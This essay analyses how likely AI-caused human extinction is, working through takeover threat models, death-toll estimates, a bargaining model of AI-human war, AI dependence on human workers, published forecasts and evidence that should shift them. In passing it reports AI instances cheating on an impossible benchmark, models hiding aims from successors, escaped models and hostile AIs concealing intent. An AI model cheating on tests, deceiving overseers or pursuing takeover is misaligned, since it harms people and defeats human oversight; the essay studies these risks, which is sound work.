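Greenblatt estimates an 85% chance that AIs have a small motive to keep people alive and an 80% chance that this motive is enough. Together these give a 68% chance that people survive the expansion because of it. He also sees perhaps a 30% chance that AIs would care much more than slightly, which he thinks reduces the chance that the motive is not enough from 20% to 15%. That raises the 68% to 72% and leaves 28%. He lowers the 28% to a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, because some AIs might not want to expand quickly. This includes a 15% chance that it kills everyone, for which he gives no calculation.

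| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| A wish to kill people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | 25% of people die on average |

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. The 5% applies only if industrial expansion hasn't already killed everyone, so the exact total is nearer 23%, but the inputs are too rough for this to matter. In the other 75% of cases, he estimates that about 35% of people die. Expected deaths are therefore:

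25% + (75% × 35%) ≈ 51%

This average can mislead because the estimates allow for many outcomes besides a takeover that kills about half of humanity, including some in which hardly anyone dies.

The result depends heavily on the 85%. A reader who commented on Greenblatt's notes put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. Changing only the 85% in Greenblatt's calculation, to 12%, raises the chance that concern is missing or too weak from 28% to 90%. Two people who agree about everything that AIs could do might therefore disagree sharply about whether anyone would survive. Greenblatt has also revised his own estimates. In an earlier comment under Soares's post, he gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that everyone would die if that happened, which implies a 33% chance that a takeover would cause extinction.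 He later cut the 50% to perhaps 20%.

### The case for all or nothing

The researcher John Clark Levin argued in 2026 that intermediate death tolls are much less likely than Greenblatt's notes suggest. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction.

Levin's main reason is that people would fight back if the oceans were about to boil. Either they would defeat the AI before it became too strong, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. For billions to die and the rest to survive, the AI would have to care enough about people to take over without killing them, but too little to mind killing billions through pollution, a combination Levin considers improbable.

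Levin also thinks societies tend to withstand damage until their defences fail, and then collapse. Hospitals keep deaths low in an epidemic until they run out of beds, and an army protects civilians until it loses. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill around half the passengers.

The comparison is weak because the passengers are all in the same crash, whereas humanity is spread across the planet. Past disasters have often killed an intermediate share of a population, as European diseases did in the Americas, and an engineered disease or a nuclear war would probably leave many survivors too. Levin's argument is better for AIs that are already in control, because if they wanted the remaining people dead, they would have no reason to stop before killing everyone.

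Finally, Levin argues that AIs may not be rational enough to weigh a month's delay against distant galaxies. He says that when current models defy people, they have usually fallen into something like delusion or taken on a malicious character. The Claude Mythos 5 incident supports the point about delusion, since the model kept writing that real systems were simulated. An AI that had convinced itself that people were simulated might kill them even if it cared about real people.

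Levin's overall estimate is a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo. He says this implies about 89% expected deaths if there is a takeover. The sum works if takeovers account for all of the last two groups and none of the first, and if the intermediate cases kill half of humanity on average:

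(29 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ (29 + 8) = 33 ÷ 37 ≈ 89%

By the same reasoning, the chance of extinction after a takeover is at most 78% (29 ÷ 37), and it is lower if some of the 29% is the zoo. The calculation also assumes that no takeover leaves nearly everyone alive. If 10 of the 63 percentage points were such takeovers, expected deaths would fall to 70% (33 ÷ 47) and the chance of extinction to at most 62% (29 ÷ 47).

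Nearly bloodless takeovers are plausible. Many human coups kill few people, because their leaders want to avoid provoking resistance. Coup leaders also want a population to rule, which AIs might not. But AIs that gained power gradually, by doing useful work, would benefit little from a massacre along the way and would risk a strong response. Levin is probably right that an established AI government would either tolerate people or eliminate them. He is less convincing about the years before that, when wars, failed takeovers and accidents could each kill some people but not everyone.

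### Trade and settlement

People and AIs might also avoid a fight because fighting is wasteful. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies a standard model of war to AIs whose power is roughly equal to humanity's. Two sides dispute resources worth 1 in total. War destroys a share *d* of them, and the AIs have a chance *p* of winning the rest. The average results of a war are:

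AIs: *p*(1 − *d*)

humanity: (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

If war would destroy a fraction *d* of the resources, the two sides' expected shares from fighting add up to 1 − *d*. Under peace there is the full 1 to divide, so there is always some division that both sides should prefer to war. For example, if the odds are even and war would destroy 20% of the resources, each side can expect 0.4 from fighting. A settlement could give each side 0.4 and leave another 0.2 to share.

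Misaligned goals don't change this result, because the model already assumes that each side cares only about its own share. AIs could also get rich lawfully by selling their work, without risking a rebellion that people might discover and defeat. This is a good reason to doubt that conflicting interests must lead to war.

But a settlement that beats war can still be terrible for humanity. Suppose the AIs have a 99% chance of winning and a war would destroy 1% of the resources. If they fight, the AIs can expect about 98% of the resources and humanity about 1%, so any deal that both sides prefer leaves humanity with between 1% and 2%. If the resources are the Earth's land, most people could not live on that share. Housing everyone as densely as in Bangladesh would take more than 4% of the land, even before anyone grew food. If the resources are a galaxy, 1% would be more than anyone could need,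 but people would have to survive until the AIs could deliver it.

Settlements can also fail, and Goldstein thinks the usual causes of failure are especially likely between AIs and people. The two sides may misjudge their chances of winning, because AI abilities are hard to measure and AIs and people have never fought a war. Suppose the AIs think they have a 90% chance of winning, people think their own chance is 50%, and war would again destroy 20% of what is at stake. The AIs will demand at least 72% of the total and people at least 40%. These add up to more than 100%, so no deal can satisfy both.

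The balance of power may also shift. If AIs are getting stronger every year, people can't trust them to keep a bargain once they are stronger, and might attack while they still have a chance. The AIs might expect this and attack first. A deal over an off switch has the same problem, because whichever side gets its way becomes more powerful.

A war that began with limited aims might also be hard to keep limited. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities because both have cities to lose. Goldstein points out that AIs may have no civilians or cities that people could spare in return, and that their data centres may be in the middle of human cities. He suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that a conflict could focus on its borders.

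Goldstein excludes AIs vastly stronger than humanity from the model, since they would lose almost nothing by fighting. So the argument is most reassuring before a takeover, while people can still do a lot of damage. Afterward, people would have little to bargain with except their work and the threat of sabotage. Both would lose value as robots improved. The AIs could then break any promise they had made, as the United States broke many of its treaties with Native American nations once it no longer needed their cooperation.

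### Why weaker AIs might be deadlier

Most of these arguments are about AIs far beyond human ability. Expert-level instances might kill more people while taking power because they would find it harder to win. A vastly superior AI could ignore resistance or disarm people without hurting them. Christiano notes that weaker AIs might have to make threats and carry them out, or might see killing people as the only way to be safe from them. Greenblatt agrees that less powerful AIs would probably kill a larger share of humanity. He adds that failed takeover attempts could also kill many people, and that a larger number of rogue AIs makes it more likely that one of them would benefit from mass death.

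Soares also argues that people who had built one superintelligence might build another, and that killing them would be easier than watching them forever. A commenter replied that a superintelligent civilisation could easily provide several AI guards for every human. Expert-level instances would be too few to do this, at least at first. If one developer's 50 million digital workers all became guards, each would have to watch 166 people. A newer model would also threaten expert-level instances more than it would threaten a superintelligence, because it might be far more capable than they were.

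But they could deal with that threat without killing everyone. Building a rival AI takes huge numbers of chips, which very few people can make. AIs that controlled the chips and the factories would have little to fear from most people. The danger of a rival therefore gives weaker AIs a strong reason to seize data centres, and perhaps to kill AI researchers, but a poor reason to kill everyone else.

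Weaker AIs would also plan less well. They might release a disease that spread further than they intended, or start a war they had meant only to threaten. Even some concern for people would not prevent such mistakes. But a mistake could also ruin the AIs. If they overestimated their robots and killed the workers who ran the power stations, they would shut down, and any surviving people would regain control.

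### How long AIs would need people

That dependence is the best protection people would have from expert-level AIs. It would end once the AI population became self-sufficient, which Ajeya Cotra defined in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 as being able to keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra thinks AIs could take over the world and hold it securely before they reached that point.

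Estimates of how long AIs would take to become self-sufficient differ greatly. In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra says self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20%. Cotra thinks humanoid robots mainly need better AI, which further progress could supply. Lee thinks their hands, durability and repair costs are also far from good enough. He also points out that small delivery robots worked well six years ago and still aren't everywhere.

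Lee's experience with real robots makes his scepticism about the next few years persuasive, but in setting his median he may have underestimated how much a very capable AI could speed up the engineering. Cotra also thinks superintelligent AIs might design tiny self-replicating machines and hardly need humanoid robots. Expert-level instances would probably have to take the slower route of building robots.

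AIs that depended on human workers might still not need most people. Cotra guesses that the current AI population depends on tens of millions of humans. Fifty million is only 0.6% of the world's population. If each of those workers needed nine others to grow food, treat the sick and so on, the AIs would have a reason to keep 500 million people alive, but that reason would not apply to the other 7.8 billion.

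In practice, the AIs would find it hard to tell which people they could do without. Lee points out that the necessary workers are scattered; a mine in Chile, for example, needs workers on site. Much of what these workers know isn't written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, even with the machines and textbooks still there. AIs that killed billions of people would probably lose some of this knowledge by accident.

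AIs would need fewer people as machines improved. Lee accepts that an AI could run a society through workers who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions exactly, perhaps a decade or more before robots could do everything. Cotra worries about the point when AIs need only thousands or hundreds of people, because they could then rely on a few they had coerced or who had joined them willingly.

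A takeover by expert-level instances in the next few years would therefore probably be bloodier than one by a superintelligence, but less likely to lead quickly to extinction. The AIs would still need some of the survivors for years or decades. During that time, they would probably try to build more capable successors and, like developers now, would face the problem of giving those systems the aims they intended. If they failed, the successors might not share whatever slight concern they had for people.

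## Combining the steps into a probability

A reader who has formed a view on each of the four steps can combine those views by multiplying them. Each number has to be conditional, which means that it assumes the earlier steps have already happened. If S₁ to S₄ stand for the four steps, the chance of extinction is:

P(extinction) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ given S₁) × P(S₃ given S₁ and S₂) × P(S₄ given S₁, S₂ and S₃)

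The third factor, for example, is the chance that AIs would win if a large population of them had already turned against people. Someone who doubts that such a population will ever exist can still put that factor at 80%.

The two readers in this table are inventions, and their numbers are only illustrations.

| Step | The doubter | The worrier |
|---|---|---|
| Enough able instances exist | 0.9 | 0.9 |
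| Something turns them against people | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| They take control, or gain the means to kill on a vast scale | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Everyone dies | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| Chance of extinction | about 0.7% | about 32% |

The worrier's total is 48 times the doubter's, although they agree about capability. Disagreement about whether the instances would turn on people contributes a factor of 5, about whether they would win a factor of 2.7, and about whether anyone would survive a factor of 3.6. News of a more capable model would do little to resolve the disagreement unless it also changed somebody's mind about the later steps. If both readers became certain of the first step, the doubter's total would still be below 1% and the worrier's would rise to 36%.

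The two readers may disagree even where both say 0.9, because neither has given a date. If the worrier instead used the 20% that Ege Erdil gave for the years up to 2029 in the debate Patel recorded, the total for those years would be about 7%. However, Erdil was talking about AI better than any human expert, which is harder to achieve than expert-level AI.

### Where the multiplication goes wrong

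The steps are linked, so multiplying their average probabilities can give the wrong answer. A world that rushes AI into use is more likely to end up with hostile instances, and also more likely to have put them in charge of something important. Suppose developers and governments are equally likely to be careful or careless. In the careful case, the instances have a 10% chance of turning hostile and, if they do, a 20% chance of winning. In the careless case, the chances are 70% and 80%. The probability that the instances turn hostile and win is therefore 2% in the careful case and 56% in the careless case, which averages to 29%. Averaging each step first and then multiplying 40% by 50% would give 20%, which is too low.

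Links between steps can also lower the total probability. The models that broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026 were reckless, and recklessness makes an AI easier to catch. If the training that makes AIs dangerous also makes them reckless, it would make hostile instances more common but less likely to win.

The same problem affects a reader who can't decide between the doubter and the worrier. Averaging their totals gives about 17%, but averaging their answers at each step and then multiplying gives less than 9%. The lower figure would be right only if being wrong about one step made a person no more likely to be wrong about the others.

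A second mistake is to split a story into more and more steps until it looks impossible. The worrier gives AIs a 0.8 chance of winning. A critic might divide that into copying the weights, finding chips, avoiding detection, getting robots and defeating resistance, and give each part 0.8. Multiplied together, the five come to 0.33, and the chance of extinction drops from 32% to 13% without any new evidence. To keep the original 0.8, each part would need about 0.96. That can be reasonable for the later parts, since AIs that had managed the first four would probably be good enough for the fifth. Some parts may also be optional, since AIs that failed to get robots could try hiring people.

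Splitting the question into steps can also make extinction look likely. If survival requires five separate successes, such as solving a technical problem and getting every developer to adopt the solution, and each has an 80% chance, humanity has only a 33% chance of surviving.

A third problem is that some routes to extinction skip a step. A terrorist might need only one instance, and a war could start because a government trusted bad advice from an AI that wasn't hostile. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, the economy gradually stops feeding people, although no one wants anybody dead. If the doubter gives AI-assisted war or terrorism a 20% chance of causing a global catastrophe, and a 1% chance that the catastrophe kills everyone, that adds 0.2%. If a slow economic squeeze has a 5% chance of happening and a 10% chance of ending in extinction, it adds another 0.5%. Together these additions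 double the doubter's total to about 1.4% but raise the worrier's only from 32% to 33%, so people with low estimates have the most reason to look for routes they have missed.

Finally, people mix up extinction with disempowerment. Without the last step, the worrier's total is 36% and the doubter's is 2.7%, four times the doubter's total for extinction. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, finds Samuel Marks's phrase grimly funny and asks what outcome could be similarly bad. Some people would answer permanent enslavement. But readers can't tell from a forecast that includes both how likely either one is.

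### Several chains instead of one

Sienicki and Sienicki reject a single multiplication for all routes because different factors matter on different routes. Their failure-mode model has a separate chain for each way trouble might start: an AI with the wrong aims, a person misusing an AI that works as intended, a careless organisation, or competitors in a race. The chains can end in extinction, a collapse that permanently destroys civilisation's prospects, or permanent disempowerment.

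On a route that involves a disaster, the harm must reach the real world, spread widely and continue despite every attempt to stop it, and then all efforts to preserve or rebuild what is left must fail. Disempowerment may not involve a disaster. People could hand over authority, gradually lose their influence over events, and eventually have no realistic way to regain it.

The model also compares what AI can do with what people can control:

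G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI is the capability of AI systems at time *t* and C_control is people's capacity to monitor, restrain and interrupt them. Neither has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate the gap. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a growing gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may be stronger than needed.

They don't estimate the probability of extinction. Their model is better than the four steps at catching missed routes, but it gives little idea of how worried to be, since the list of barriers would be the same whether each had a 1% or a 90% chance of failing. A reader can combine the two approaches by multiplying the probabilities along each chain, then adding the results for the chains that end in extinction, without counting the same disaster twice. The doubter's 1.4% is a small example of this calculation.

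### What people have estimated

Estimates from before 2025 are mostly of historical interest, because the people who made them had not seen AI prove famous theorems or hundreds of AI instances join an attack on a company.

A 2022 forecasting tournament included AI experts and 89 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gives the superforecasters' estimates for the end of the century as a 0.38% chance that AI causes extinction and a 2.1% chance that it causes a catastrophe killing at least 10% of people. A reader's comment on the website of the podcast The Studies Show gives the AI experts' median for extinction as 3.9%, about ten times as high. The comment also quotes the organisers' finding that the two groups' estimates barely converged, even after participants had read one another's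 reasons and worked in the same teams.

One participant commented on Astral Codex Ten that the tournament wasn't really designed for getting deep into particular disagreements. The participant also thought that most of the people worried about AI had only a surface understanding of machine learning. The lack of agreement may therefore be due as much to the tournament's format as to the question itself.

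Surveys of researchers usually combine extinction with other outcomes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* asked 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Depending on the wording, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports a December 2024 survey in which the median answer was 10% for extinction or extreme disempowerment. A quarter of the answers were at or below 1% and a quarter at or above 25%.

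In 2023 Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, made up of 15% for AIs that people build and 7% for smarter AIs that those AIs go on to build. He gave an 11% chance that a takeover would kill most humans within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. "Most" meant more than half, so the 11% is not an estimate of extinction. Multiplying his 22% by Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction after a takeover gives 5.5%, though the two may have meant different kinds of takeover. Christiano warned that his numbers changed from day to day and should be treated as having about half a significant figure.

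The roughly even chance that Christiano gave in November 2026 for AI built as fast as possible is close to the 50% or so he gave in 2023 for AIs that people build if nobody tried to prevent a takeover. The 22% is a less suitable comparison because it allowed for such efforts, so it doesn't show that his estimate has more than doubled.

His view of the timing is now more alarming. He calls the risk of a takeover within three years "high". He puts the risk for the next year alone at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He says he didn't base any of these numbers on a quantitative model.

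In an interview the same month, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year. If the takeover would require such an AI, dividing the 10% by 33% gives a 30% chance that the AI, once it existed, would both try and succeed. The doubter's second and third steps multiply to 3% and the worrier's to 40%, so Christiano is much closer to the worrier on these steps. The 30% is rough because the one in three assumes no slowdown and the 10% may not.

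Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" in a BBC interview in September 2026. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, also quotes Hinton's caveat that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". His 10% matches the lower limit of Hubinger's estimate, but Hubinger was talking about the death of all humans within a decade, and Hinton was less specific about both the outcome and the date.

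Harford also describes a newer method. Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that includes the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, uses AI systems to forecast AI harms of different sizes. Their forecasts give a less than 0.5% chance that AI kills roughly a billion people by 2030, and less than 5% by 2050. Killing everyone would include killing a billion people, so their probabilities for extinction can't consistently be higher. But much of the information these systems rely on comes from human writing, so their forecasts are not an independent check on human opinion.

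| Date | Who | Question | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Superforecasters | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Tournament |
| 2022 | AI experts | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3.9% | Tournament |
| 2023 | Christiano | AI takeover | 22% | Personal judgement |
| 2023 | Christiano | Most humans die because of a takeover, within ten years of powerful AI | 11% | Personal judgement |
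| 2023 | AI authors | Outcomes as bad as extinction | At least 10%, according to 38–51% of them | Survey |
| December 2024 | Researchers, in Hanania | Extinction or extreme disempowerment | 10% (median) | Survey |
| September 2026 | Hinton, in Harford | "Doom" | 10% | Remark in an interview |
| September 2026 | AI forecasters, in Harford | AI kills about a billion people by 2050 | Under 5% | Automated forecasts |
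| November 2026 | Christiano, in Constantin | AI takeover in the next year | About 10% | Personal judgement |
| November 2026 | Christiano | AI takeover if people build AI as fast as they can | About 50% | Personal judgement |

The Irish Times also reports that nine expert forecasters in 2023 gave a 30.5% chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200. The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks the superforecasters' low figures are probably closer to the truth, but says estimates are "all over the place because we are clueless". The spread is a reason to distrust anyone's exact figure, but it doesn't justify settling on a low one, since we could be overlooking a large danger as easily as a small one.

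A low forecast may also depend on people taking the danger seriously. A commenter on Hanania's article points out that some optimists are probably assuming governments will restrict the technology. Anyone who used these optimists' forecasts to argue against restrictions would be undermining one of the reasons the forecasts are low.

### Gowers's attempt

Timothy Gowers, a mathematician and Fields medallist, came to the question as an outsider after Jacob Tsimerman, who co-wrote the taxonomy of omnicide, asked him to join the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) admits that he had worried more about climate change and had avoided reading about AI, partly because he feared it would leave him with moral duties he didn't want.

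Gowers sorts arguments into layers. The first layer is the objections people think of straight away, the second is the standard answers to them, the third is the answers to those answers, and so on. He says his own objections were in the first layer until recently. In January 2025 he recorded a conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky that was never released. His main argument in it was that an AI could not want to kill anyone unless it had wants.

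Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, writes the estimate that Gowers builds from this as:

P(doom) = P(W) × P(K given W) × P(A given K and W)

W means that AIs have wants, K that they want to kill people, and A that they have the power to do so. Gowers now puts the probability of W at "basically 100%". He counts an AI as having a want if its behaviour can reasonably be seen as fulfilling an aim, whether or not the AI feels anything. He thinks the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents show beyond reasonable doubt that AIs can have wants in this sense.

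Gowers says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular level of worry. He hopes only that people who dismiss the danger for first-layer reasons will learn the answers to them.

His first factor is so high because the definition is so easy to meet. An instance that goes to great lengths to pass a test wants something, but wanting a high score is very different from wanting to kill. K therefore has to account for nearly all the difficulty of the second step. His third factor combines most of the other questions, including how capable the AIs are, whether they could win and whether anyone would survive. The chain also leaves out people who order an attack and AIs that kill as a by-product, unless K is broadened to include them.

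Cheung's reply, published two weeks after the essay, defends the definition. People already say that a cat scratching at the door wants to come in, without asking what it feels. He recommends using human words to predict what an AI will do, without assuming that it resembles a human in every way. In the Hugging Face incident, the instances went to extreme lengths for a pointless test. Someone who assumed they were like humans in every way might not have expected this, since no sensible person would do it. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks were unintentionally impossible, and instances trained to be persistent kept looking for ways to cheat. Cheung thinks the useful questions are what AIs want and what they will do to get it.

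How worried we should be also depends on the number of lives at stake. Gowers reports Tsimerman's view that if mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. By the same arithmetic, the doubter's 0.7% amounts to about 56 million expected deaths, close to the number of people who die each year from all causes, so a small probability doesn't justify ignoring the problem. But Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* warns that almost any sacrifice looks acceptable when weighed against extinction. The estimate of eight million lives also has no basis if the 0.1% was made up.

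### Whether evidence could prove anyone wrong

Arithmetic gives some support to Heidy Khlaaf's complaint that nobody can prove or disprove these forecasts. Suppose the doubter and the worrier both meant their figures to cover the next ten years, and a third reader thinks each is equally likely to be right. Nobody will be left to score the forecasts if humanity dies out, and if it survives the ten years, the reader should still give the worrier about a 40% chance of having been right.

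Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that they reposted in October 2026. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers, but there are no records of similar extinctions. Without records, forecasters need a reliable theory like the one astronomers use to estimate the danger from asteroids, and no such theory exists for AI. Estimates of extinction risk from AI therefore rest on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government shouldn't impose burdens on people because of a number it can't explain to them.

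The published probabilities of extinction are judgements rather than measurements. But a government that does nothing is also relying on a judgement about the danger, even if it never writes down a number. Forecasters can also offer more than a number. For example, a minister could explain a rule about securing model weights by pointing to past break-ins, without mentioning a probability of extinction.

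In 1942, scientists on the project that became the Manhattan Project asked whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere and cause human extinction. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others compared how fast the reactions could release energy with how fast the air would lose it, and found that the reactions could not sustain themselves. Homeland Security News Wire calls for AI researchers to be as disciplined, and to examine capability, likelihood and consequences separately. Researchers can calculate some parts of the argument, such as the number of chips or the heat from industry, but not what millions of AI instances would do.

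Confident denials are no easier to test. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira debates the podcast host Prakash Narayanan, who puts the chance at "literally zero". Asked whether something far more shocking than the Hugging Face incident could change his mind, Narayanan replied that he already expected much crazier events and still ruled out the death of all humans. Under the rules of probability, no evidence can change a forecast of exactly zero, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Narayanan also gives a 5% chance that every human body will be discarded for silicon by 2050, which some people would count as extinction. His reason for the zero is easier to test. He thinks markets will stop any single AI from taking control of the future, because somebody has to pay for every data centre.

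Forecasts about the separate steps can be tested much sooner. Suppose the worrier sees a 60% chance that within two years a developer will catch a model secretly shaping its successor's aims, and the doubter sees a 10% chance. If that happens, the undecided reader's confidence in the worrier should rise from 50% to 86%. If it doesn't, it should fall to 31%, a bigger drop than ten years of survival would justify. Tetlock's project takes a similar approach, with questions that start with losses of a billion pounds or a thousand lives, which people can observe and count.

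### What should change each number

For the first step, the most useful evidence is AI agents completing weeks of open-ended work without people stepping in to fix it. The estimate should rise if expert reviewers start accepting research that agents planned and carried out themselves, or if outsiders can confirm that AI research has sped up several times over. It should fall if models keep setting records on problems with checkable answers while reviewers keep rejecting their papers. The number of tokens used per finished project also matters, because it determines how many expert-level instances a given number of chips can support.

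RAND's four requirements for an AI that could kill everyone also work as indicators. The first, the objective of causing extinction, belongs to the second step. Worrying signs would include instances that cooperate for something other than a test score, keep going after learning that the harm is real, or pass hidden aims to later models. It would be worse if the same aims appeared in several developers' models. An estimate should fall if researchers plant hidden aims in models and other researchers reliably find them. Christiano thinks no single current method has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, so a method that survived serious attempts to defeat it would be important news. A fall in cheating counts for less, unless the testers can show that the model didn't know it was being tested.

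RAND's next two requirements, control of physical systems and the ability to persuade or deceive people, matter mainly for the third step. The chance of a takeover goes up if armies let AI fire weapons without a human decision, if someone finds an escaped model paying for its own servers, or if a large company discovers that it can't operate for a day without its AI. It goes down if governments know where the large stocks of chips are and if hospitals, banks and power companies regularly practise running without AI.

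The last requirement, surviving without human maintenance, is the best single indicator for the fourth step. Robots that repair other robots, and mines or chip factories that run for months without staff, should raise an estimate a good deal. So should factories that make the most powerful greenhouse gases for no clear customer. Better disease surveillance, well-supplied isolated communities and tighter checks on orders for synthetic DNA should lower it. Evidence that models protect people even when they believe nobody is grading them would also lower it, though researchers would have trouble proving what the models believed.

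A lack of visible hostility is only weakly reassuring, because a hostile AI that was waiting to act would hide it. It is much more reassuring if there are no self-maintaining factories, because a supply chain that stretches from mines to data centres is hard to hide. The signs of the fourth step would therefore probably be the easiest to see, but by the time they appeared, people might already have handed over much of the power they would need to respond.

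A forecaster can answer Khlaaf by writing down in advance how much each observation would change the estimate. The doubter might promise to raise the probability of the second step from 0.1 to 0.3 if two developers independently found models hiding the same harmful aim. That would triple the total to about 2%, and anyone could check whether the doubter kept the promise.
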